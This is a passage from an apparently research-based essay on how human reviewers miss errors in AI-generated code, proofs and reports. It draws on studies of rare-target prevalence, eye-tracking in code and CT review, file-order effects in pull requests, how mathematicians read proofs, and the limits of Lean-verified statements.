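This conflicts less with the other evidence than it seems to, for two reasons. These studies tested expectations, and being led to expect few nodules may affect a reader less than months of looking at normal scans. Two of them also measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms at every criterion. Like d′, this area can stay the same while the reader becomes stricter and misses more.

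The same issue arose in an earlier laboratory study of radiologists by David Gur and colleagues. They found that prevalence did not change the area under the curve, but their 2008 reanalysis of the data found that prevalence had changed the readers' confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a shift in criterion.

### Finding out about one's mistakes

A reviewer can adjust to the true error rate only if they have some idea what it is. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale fell from 50% to 10%. People told after every answer whether they were right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while people given no feedback became more willing.

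Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious.

In searches for a target among other objects, removing feedback seems to weaken the prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every trial, and Dewis and colleagues found the usual effect without feedback. If the effect did reverse in code review, a programmer who never learned about missed errors might become more suspicious as errors grew rarer.

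Code reviewers also learn more about their false alarms than about the errors they miss. If they object to a sound line, its author can explain within hours why it is right, but a missed error may cause trouble only months later, or nobody may ever trace it back to the review. This feedback should make reviewers more hesitant to report possible errors.

### Long watches and wandering minds

Rare errors also make checking dull. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment prompted by radar operators missing signals. People watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

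In Mackworth's task, a moment's inattention was enough to miss a signal permanently. An error in a report stays on the page, so a reader who notices that their mind has wandered can go back. We therefore can't assume that accuracy declines in the same way during self-paced reading. Evans and colleagues point out that people miss rare targets more often even when they can look for as long as they like, but this shows an effect of rarity, not of time spent. Some of the decline during a watch may come from people learning how rare the signals are.

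Dewis and colleagues tested whether inattention explains the prevalence effect in self-paced search. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering accounts for most of the prevalence effect.

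The link between mind wandering and errors is convincing, but mind wandering is a less convincing explanation of the prevalence effect. Mind wandering made people slower to decide that a display had no target, whereas low prevalence made them faster. The statistical evidence is also mixed. For displays that contained a target, one measure favoured a model in which prevalence affected neither accuracy nor how often people's minds wandered, but another barely distinguished this model from the alternatives. If people's minds don't wander more when targets are rare, mind wandering can't explain why they miss rare targets more often.

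None of this shows how quickly people get worse at checking as they read a long AI-written report. Comparing the first and last files of a code review wouldn't show it either, because those files also differ in content.

### What happens as AI output improves

If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers will see errors less often and should miss a larger share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, argues that this can raise the cost of verifying highly accurate output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more accurate, employers have to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant.

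Reviewers miss a larger share of a better system's errors, but fewer errors still get through in total. At the miss rates from the mammography study, reviewers would let through 60 errors per 1,000 items if half of the items were faulty, but only three if 1% were. The total would rise only if the volume of work grew faster than the number of missed errors per item fell. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency's applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

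Particular kinds of error can be much rarer than errors in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the gap. People who review AI output face both rarity and unfamiliarity, since they may see a wrong variable name every day but a subtle security flaw only once a year.

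It is also unclear whether a code reviewer adapts to the error rate per function or per change. If 2% of functions are faulty and errors occur independently, a change with 50 functions has a 64% chance of containing at least one faulty function. A reviewer who thinks about the whole change therefore has good reason to keep looking, while one who judges each function separately will nearly always be right to pass it. In most of the experiments, people gave one answer per display, so this question hardly arose.

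Checking less as errors become rarer can also be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works this out for a financial brief in which checking every figure takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. In a test with different stated error rates, an AI model acting as the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted. Since no human reviewer was tested, this result is not direct evidence about people.

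Recent studies with human participants come close to the question but don't answer it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many AI errors people saw, but used bids to measure their willingness to use the AI, not their ability to find errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling examples for AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its experiments, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the examples were targets, and combining more people's judgements made the result worse. For example, if three people each independently miss 60% of targets, a majority vote will miss about 65%. Flagging an example whenever any one of them does would reduce the misses to about 22%, but would raise more false alarms.

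The missing experiment would place the same errors in AI-written code or reports while varying how much of the surrounding work was faulty. Researchers could plant these errors, but doing so raises the error rate that reviewers experience. The researchers would therefore need to plant very few and run the experiment for a long time, as Evans and colleagues did with the mammograms.

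## How length and order spread attention: code files and image stacks

Unlike a sentence, an X-ray or a short function, a lung scan or a large code change doesn't fit on one screen, so the reviewer has to scroll and decide where to look first and what to go back to. Those decisions affect which errors the reviewer finds. The order in which a code review tool lists the files can also affect which errors are found.

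### The first look through a program

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), an early eye-tracking study of code review, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues asked five graduate students to review six programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one planted logic error, and the students knew this. They had up to five minutes per program and stopped when they found the error. Three of the 30 recordings were too poor to use.

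The students usually read quickly through the whole program and then concentrated on a few parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Uwano and colleagues call this first reading a scan and measured its length as the time a student took to look at 80% of the lines. Because some students read faster than others, the researchers divided each student's scan times and error-finding times by that student's own average for each.

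Students found errors faster when they had scanned for longer. The journal version of the study, *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review* (2007), reports a correlation of −0.57 between scanning time and the time taken to find the error. When a student scanned for less time than usual, finding the error took up to 2.5 times as long as average. One student scanned a program that tests for prime numbers in about half their usual time and never found the error.

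Uwano and colleagues think that a careful scan helps people pick out suspicious lines, while a hasty one leads them to spend too long on irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but 27 reviews by five people are weak evidence. The programs also differed in length and difficulty, and dividing by a student's average doesn't remove those differences. For example, one 16-line program had a subtle rounding error, so it could have been quick to scan even though the error was slow to find. A few programs like that would produce the same correlation even if careful scanning didn't help.

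Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, partly repeated the experiment with a larger group and also found a link between scan time and detection time. But their experts scanned for less time than the novices and still performed better. Both results could be true, because experts may need less time to get the same overview, while any reviewer might do worse after scanning faster than they usually do. It would therefore make little sense to set the same minimum scan time for every reviewer.

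In *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024), 34 people reviewed programs of at most 50 lines. The researchers divided each session into three equal periods. Both novices and experienced programmers made more fixations per second early on, which fits a quick look followed by closer study. More experienced programmers were also more likely to find the errors (correlation 0.62). But the study counted anyone with at least five years of programming as an expert, and the average participant was 25, so it shows little about very experienced reviewers.

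All of these programs were short enough to read in a minute or so. Someone reviewing several thousand lines probably can't start by looking at most of the code, and may have to get an overview from file names and function headings instead. We don't know whether that helps as much as looking at the code itself.

### Following the program instead of the page

Hauser and colleagues report that earlier studies found top-to-bottom reading of code mostly among novices, while more competent programmers jumped around more. This makes sense because a computer doesn't always run the lines in the order they appear. A line near the bottom may call a function near the top, and a reviewer who wants to know what happens next has to go there.

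Reviewers also jump back to refresh their memory. In the study by Uwano and colleagues, the students looked back at the declarations of 51.8% of the variables soon after first seeing them used. They also returned to lines where a variable had recently appeared. One student reached the line that prints an average, looked back at the line that calculates it, and then at the loop that adds up the numbers. Neither habit was significantly linked to performance, though a study this small could easily miss a link.

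Researchers studying how programmers maintain software have linked one form of jumping around, which they call thrashing, to lower effectiveness, so jumping isn't in itself a sign of skill. A recording of the jumps also doesn't show why someone made them. When Uwano and colleagues asked their students what they had been thinking, the students mostly described general strategies. After seeing a replay of their eye movements, the students could explain why they had checked some lines and not others. One had assumed that an input step was correct because it was "written in a typical way", the kind of expectation that can hide an error.

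One of the few studies of longer programs, *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), recorded 11 programmers for up to two hours each as they looked for memory errors in three large C programs. The programmers were working from existing bug reports, so unlike most people reviewing a new change, they knew there was an error to find.

### Scanners and drillers

In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements and scrolling as they searched stacks of CT slices for lung nodules, and found two main strategies. "Scanners" look over most of a slice before scrolling on. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lung while they scroll quickly through the stack, then do the same for another quarter.

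Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules than scanners, according to *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research. They also had a smaller share of search misses. But the radiologists had chosen their own strategies, and drillers tended to have more experience with chest CTs, so experience might explain the advantage.

*Characteristics of expert search behavior* (2021) addressed this problem by accounting for experience when comparing strategies. Drilling was still associated with better accuracy, and people who covered more of the images were much more accurate. Experience was unrelated to several measures of how quickly or broadly people searched. This makes it less likely that drilling is only a sign of seniority. An experiment that randomly assigned people to each strategy would provide better evidence, since people who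 choose to drill may differ in other ways.

Drilling probably helps because nodules seem to pop up when a reader keeps their eyes still and scrolls. A nodule is roughly a ball, so it appears and disappears within a few slices, while a blood vessel continues through many slices and drifts sideways. *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images* supports this explanation. It calculated which places stood out within a slice and which stood out because they changed between slices. Scanners' fixations matched the first set better, and drillers' fixations matched the second better.

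Drilling may not be the best strategy for every target. A large, faint lesion that changes little from one slice to the next might not stand out during scrolling. In *When to Drill and When to Scan*, Zhang and Eckstein note that nobody yet knows when or why either strategy works better, and they built a computer model of an ideal searcher to investigate. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* added measures of scrolling to the usual measures of eye movement, because the original classification relied on how far the eyes moved within a slice.

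In code, the closest equivalent to drilling might be following one piece of data, such as a user's input, through every file that handles it. Reading each file to the end before opening the next would be more like scanning. We can't infer from the CT results which is better for code, because a wrong value doesn't stand out when a reviewer scrolls past it. A fair test would need errors that reviewers can recognize only by following the data.

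### The last file in a code review

Popular code review tools such as GitHub list the changed files in alphabetical order. Reviewers tend to start at the top, so a file's name can affect how much attention it gets. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied this in *First Come First Served*, using records of past reviews and then an experiment.

The records covered 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only about 12% of the requests received review comments from people. Within a pull request, files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Their model implies that the last of ten files had about 27% lower odds of receiving a comment than a similar file at the top.

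Reviewers sometimes make a point once and don't repeat it for later files, which would also produce this pattern. The researchers checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in only eight. Files with names early in the alphabet may also contain more important code, which is harder to rule out. The experiment avoided this problem by moving the same files to different positions.

In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers had planted an error in the first file and another in the last, without telling the participants. In one, members at levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount according to the documentation, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" instruction made the program double the cost of shipping to the UK. The researchers randomly assigned which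 error each participant would see first.

| | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Found the discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Found the shipping error | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't. They were 34/22, or 1.55, when the file came first and 18/32, or 0.56, when it came last. The share of people who found the error fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 41%.

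Some later papers confuse the odds with the probability. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of developers, Rahman, Codabux and Roy write that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file. That would put the detection rate there at about 22%, when it was actually 36%. Elsewhere they write that people were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, which happens to be close to the true figure for the discount error, 69%. Both versions also leave out the other error, for which the difference was much smaller.

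The results for the shipping error were not statistically significant, but position may still have had an effect. More people found the error when it was in the first file, and with groups of this size the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for the first file to a 28-point advantage. The gap between the two errors could also be chance. Better reviewers in one group can't explain the results, because each group did better on the error it saw first.

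If position does matter more for some errors than others, the effort needed to find them is a reasonable explanation. To notice the discount error, a reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation. One participant who missed it said they hadn't read the documentation carefully enough. A missing "break" is a familiar pattern that people can recognise without understanding the rest of the program, and one participant said they look for it every time. Reviewers may keep recognising familiar patterns after they stop comparing carefully, but Fregnan and colleagues didn't test this.

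Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The study did not use eye tracking, so some of the extra time may have been spent getting started with the task. Satisfaction of search doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who found one error were about as likely as others to find the second. Their attention may have declined, or they may have had trouble keeping the earlier files in mind. The file's position made a large difference to whether participants found the discount error, even though the change was only about 250 lines long.

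Of the participants, 73% said position had made no difference to whether they found the discount error. Developers seem more worried about file order when they think about their work in general. In a survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 63.9% feared that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it did, and only 10.2% considered it the best order.

Many reviewers also don't follow the order in which files are listed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 23,000 pull requests in which reviewers commented out of alphabetical order 44.6% of the time. Position could therefore matter less in everyday work than in the experiment, though it could also matter more, because ordinary changes can contain many more than five files.

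### Whether later files have more bugs

If reviewers check later files less carefully, more bugs should survive in them. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for these bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. The researchers counted a file as containing a bug that the review had missed if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the programmers' descriptions of their changes.

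By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files in position 30. The difference is tiny, though statistically significant because the study included 756,814 cases. The average position was 8.95 for files with a later bug fix and 8.58 for the others, so a file's position would hardly help predict whether it needed a fix.

A later bug fix is also weak evidence that a reviewer missed something. The fix may correct an error that predates the reviewed change or one that came from a change in requirements. The study includes only files that somebody changed again, so it leaves out files that never needed another change and bugs that nobody has found. This selection helps explain the overall rate of 57%, which would be implausibly high as a rate of missed bugs in ordinary files.

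The researchers checked 384 descriptions by hand and found that their keywords identified bug fixes very accurately. But this accuracy doesn't show that the bug was present during the earlier review or that a careful reviewer could have found it.

Position also depends on the size of the pull request, since only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in position 30. The rise from 56.7% to 61.5% could therefore reflect a difference between small and large pull requests, even if reviewers read every file equally well. Rahman and colleagues also didn't control for how complex each file was or how often people changed it, although both are known to predict bugs. The study is compatible with a small effect of position but adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

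When a pull request changed two or three files, more than 60% of the files had a later bug fix. The rate was 35.1% for pull requests that changed ten files and more than 59% for the largest ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them, so changes of around ten files offer the best balance.

That explanation may be partly right, but it doesn't account well for such a deep dip. A project that often made the same routine change to ten files at once could produce the dip without any difference in how people reviewed the code. Bug fixes often involve small changes too, and a file that has just needed one fix may soon need another. Aiming for ten files per change because of this result would be a mistake.

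After allowing for the size of the pull request, files that later had a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Comments may still help prevent bugs, since difficult code probably attracts more comments and also causes more bugs. But many comments concern style or ask for clarification, and a manager shouldn't take a long discussion under a file as evidence that the file is correct.

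### Errors spread across several files

Delocalised defects, which a reviewer can see only by considering distant parts of the code together, can span several files. One file might contain a function that returns nothing when it can't find a customer, while code in another file uses the result without checking that a customer was found. To find the error, the reviewer has to remember that the function can return nothing until they reach the code that uses it, or realise they need to go back and check.

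Fregnan and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli in which reviewers with a larger working memory capacity were better at finding delocalised defects, but capacity was only weakly related to finding other kinds. If reviewers with better memories were simply better programmers, we would expect them to find more of both. This suggests that memory itself helps reviewers find delocalised defects, although the evidence is still correlational.

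Alphabetical order can make these defects harder to find by putting unrelated files between two that belong together. On a single screen, a reviewer can look back at an earlier line in a fraction of a second, as the students in the study by Uwano and colleagues often did. Across files, the reviewer has to scroll or open another file, then find their place again. They may rely on memory instead, especially if they feel fairly sure what the earlier code did.

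The distance between related files could make errors harder to find, in addition to any effect of a file coming last. The experiment on file position can't show how much this distance matters, because its researchers deliberately kept links between distant files to a minimum and used two errors that were each contained in one file.

A change to one function can break code in a file that nobody touched, but review tools normally show only the files that changed. A reviewer could read every line of the change carefully and still miss the problem unless they looked at the other file. Someone who knows the project well may remember that file, but a person reviewing code in a project largely written by an AI system may never have read it.

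### How much code to review at once

A common rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes largely from Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software. Its 2006 book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, described reviews at Cisco in which reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes were larger.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, even apart from the company's interest in selling a review tool. Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so a low number of reported defects could mean reviewers missed many or there were few to find. Large changes often include repetitive code, which may have fewer defects per line. A limit of 200 to 400 lines may still be sensible, but the data don't show that people suddenly get worse at reviewing beyond it. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, many people missed errors in a change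 well within the limit.

The data from *Does Order Matter?* also suggest that reviewers spread their comments more thinly over larger changes. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file pull request had a hypothetical 30% chance of receiving a comment, this rate would lower that chance to 15% in a pull request of 12 files and 6% in one of 22. Some of the decline must come from large changes that repeat a simple edit in many files and need little discussion.

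These studies did not separate AI-written changes from human-written ones. The same limits on attention and memory should apply to reviewing both. But a person takes days to write a large change by hand, and colleagues may learn about it along the way. An AI system can produce a change of the same size in minutes, so its reviewer may see all of it for the first time at once.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones would make each file more likely to get attention, but it could make delocalised defects harder to find. If one pull request contains the function that sometimes returns nothing and another contains the code that relies on it, two people may each approve a change that looks correct. Even a single reviewer might see the second part several days after the first. Keeping related files together should avoid much of this problem, but a strict limit on the number of lines could make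 it worse.

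## Checking arguments: mathematical proofs and research reports

In a proof or a research report, every sentence can be correct by itself while the argument fails. One line may not follow from the line before it, or a source may not support the claim that cites it. To check for these errors, the reviewer has to supply something that isn't on the page, such as the reason one line follows from another or the contents of the source. An eye tracker can record whether the reviewer compared two lines, but not whether they thought of the right reason.

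### Where mathematicians look in a proof

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Each person read six short arguments, with no time limit, and decided whether each was a valid proof. The first four were different attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too.

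Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. One started with n = 3m, which assumes the statement to be proved. The mathematicians rejected all three every time, while the students rejected them in only 26 of 54 cases, about the rate expected from guessing.

The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same total time on the formulae (370 seconds for the students and 349 for the mathematicians, over the six proofs), but the percentages imply that the mathematicians spent about two minutes longer on the words in between. Most of the logic of a proof is in the words, so Inglis and Alcock think the students paid less attention to whether the argument held together.

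The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, 79 times per proof compared with 53. Most of the extra moves went back and forth between neighbouring lines. Some of these moves may be tracker errors, but these should be about as common in both groups, so they don't easily explain the difference.

Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the unstated reasons why one line follows from another. For example, one attempted proof of the theorem about 3 goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The warrant is that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. A reader has to notice that the step needs a reason, work out what the reason is and judge whether it is sound.

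To test this idea, they took one proof and counted how often each reader went from a line to the one before it and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, and the students 5.0 more times. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the proof had six steps that needed a warrant and only two that didn't. If the figures are totals, as they seem to be, anyone who went back and forth more at every step would also show a larger difference.

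The mathematicians caught every clear mistake, so the study shows how experts read when they succeed. It can't show whether an expert who misses an error in a proof skipped the line, misread it or accepted a bad reason for it.

### A flawed proof, line by line

The proof they used for that count is supposed to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. A slightly shortened version follows.

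| Line | Claim | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. | Look back at the theorem to confirm that this is its opposite |
| 2 | List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. | Look back at line 1, since only a finite collection can end at pₙ |
| 3 | Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4. | Nothing, because this is a definition |
| 4 | a leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. | Go back to line 3 for the formula and line 1 for the kind of prime |
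| 5 | Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. | Try some numbers |
| 6 | Each prime on the list divides p₁p₂…pₙ but doesn't divide 4. | Go back to line 2 and notice that these primes are all odd |
| 7 | So no prime on the list divides a. | Combine line 6 with line 3 |
| 8 | So a leaves remainder 1 but has no prime factor that does. | Combine lines 4 and 7, and recall from line 2 that the list was complete |
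| 9 | This is a contradiction. | Compare line 8 with line 5 |

Line 5 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The proof's construction produces this case when 5 is the only prime on the list, since a is then 5 + 4 = 9. With 5 and 13 on the list, a is 69, or 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3. The theorem is true, but it needs a different proof.

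A similar line would be correct in the standard proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so an odd number that leaves remainder 3 must have at least one prime factor that leaves remainder 3. A reader who half-remembers that proof could easily accept line 5, much as the experienced programmer mistook an altered bubble sort for the original.

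Moving back and forth between lines wouldn't expose this error, because line 5 doesn't depend on any other line. The reader has to stop and think of an example. Inglis and Alcock cite an earlier study by Keith Weber in which mathematicians sometimes tested a step this way. On a recording, both this test and simple confusion would probably look like a long pause on line 5 or a glance away from the screen.

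Lines 8 and 9 depend on lines several places above them, but readers in both groups seldom jumped between lines that far apart. Only three kinds of jump between non-neighbouring lines happened more than once per reader on average. People can probably remember most of a nine-line proof without looking back. In a fifty-page argument, a reader who relies on memory may not notice that the claim used on page 40 is slightly stronger than the one established on page 6.

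### Experts who disagree about validity

The mathematicians disagreed about the three arguments without a clear mistake.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it, of 12 | Students who accepted it, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, proved by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, in a few lines | 5 | 4 |
| The integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |

Some objections concerned style. One mathematician said the proof by contradiction had most of the right ingredients but in the wrong order. Other objections were more serious. The argument about the integral relies on unspecified properties of the number e, and one mathematician worried that these properties already assumed a lot of calculus. Another said it was unclear how the argument defined logarithms and exponentials.

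These experts may have missed problems that their colleagues noticed, in which case a short conversation would bring them into agreement, or they may have different standards for how much a proof can leave unsaid. The comments on the integral fit the second explanation better, because one of the critics thought the argument was probably valid but left too much hidden. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study disagreed less, with one or two dissenting on two of the four proofs. Both samples are too small to show how common such disagreement is.

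Disagreement of this kind makes it harder to measure how well people check proofs, because for half of these arguments the experts couldn't agree on whether there was an error. When an organisation asks one mathematician to approve an AI-written proof, the verdict also partly reflects that person's standards. To find out whether the steps are true, the organisation would do better to ask the reviewer to name any step they couldn't justify than to ask for a verdict.

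### Whether mathematicians skim first

Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed for his 2008 study said they skimmed a proof for an overview before reading the details. A reader who does this should look at the last line early. In the experiment at Loughborough, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time on average, and the students after 66%. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so in the experiment.

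Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos objected in 2013 that averages hide differences between individual readings. Looking at each reading separately, they concluded that, for one proof, half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that one early fixation on the last line means very little, since a blink or head movement can cause it. In one recording, the reader's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return to it until 51%. Inglis and Alcock argued that the shortest real read-through took about 30% of the reading time.

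The reply is convincing about stray fixations, but it doesn't quite settle whether mathematicians skim. In their code review study, Uwano and colleagues counted a first look that took about 30% of the review time as a scan, so the dispute is partly about what "skimming" means.

The proofs were also short, and an overview should be more useful for a long paper. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore asked ten mathematicians to read a research paper from their own field as if they were going to write a short review. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long and took 17 to 65 minutes to read. The researchers counted readers as skimming if their attention, with stray fixations smoothed out, reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. Nobody skimmed, five people read roughly straight through, and three read through and then reread particular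 sections.

In a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock calculate that if 92% of mathematicians skim, finding no skims among ten people would be almost impossible. But people who skim only occasionally can also agree with that statement. If each of them skimmed one paper in five, the chance of seeing no skims in ten readings would be about 11%. Participants also had to move through the paper one page at a time, which made it awkward to look ahead. The recordings are still good evidence that mathematicians don't routinely make a quick first pass. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians might regard the whole hour as a skim, and read line by line only afterwards or not at all.

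None of these ten people had been asked to look for errors, but that may have made little difference to their eye movements. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, compared how experts and novices moved their eyes when told to judge a proof and when told to understand it, and found negligible differences between the two tasks. Proofreaders, however, read differently when they look for wrong words than when they read for meaning. Perhaps nobody can follow a proof without checking its steps, or perhaps the checking happens in thought and doesn't affect where the eyes go. Either way, a manager probably can't tell from a gaze recording whether a mathematician was testing an AI-written proof or just following it.

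### What a proof assistant settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone who checked only one of those two might have found nothing wrong, because the error was in a different manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

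Three withdrawals in a day don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully by then. One mathematician checking a manuscript a day, an optimistic pace for research mathematics, would need about three working years to get through the whole set. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

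A proof assistant can take over much of this checking. This program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, down to the basic rules of logic. People used to translate proofs into formal language by hand, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do the translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

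No one has to read those lines to check that each step follows, but someone does have to read the statement at the top, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes what the code states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, even though nobody could prove it.

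A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass. Consider two sentences, invented here for illustration:

- For every n ≥ 3, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.
- There are no positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for every n ≥ 3.

The first is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove. The second is only the claim that no single choice of a, b and c works for all values of n, which can be proved in a few lines. Since c would have to be larger than a and b, (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it can't stay equal to 1. Lean would rightly accept that proof, but a reader expecting Fermat's Last Theorem could easily mistake the second sentence for the first.

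About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three it withdrew did not. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could still assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

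A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but sometimes the statement depends on many definitions. Lean's main library of formal mathematics, which human experts check, has more than 100,000 definitions but still lacks many that research needs. Stating one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many journal articles. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

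The post argues that the best evidence for those definitions is that the proof works. This makes sense for many mistakes, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A working proof gives less protection against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove than it should be. A reviewer can test for this by asking for formal proofs of simple facts about each definition, such as the known size of a group. The reviewer then has less to judge by eye, but someone still has to choose the right facts to test.

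### Planted errors in research papers

A proof assistant can't check most research reports, because their conclusions depend on data, methods and other people's findings. Journals rely on peer reviewers, and medical journals have tested them by planting errors in manuscripts. None of these tests used eye tracking, so they show what reviewers reported but not what they looked at.

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent a made-up paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who assessed it, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. That year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a leading medical journal, had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two of them.

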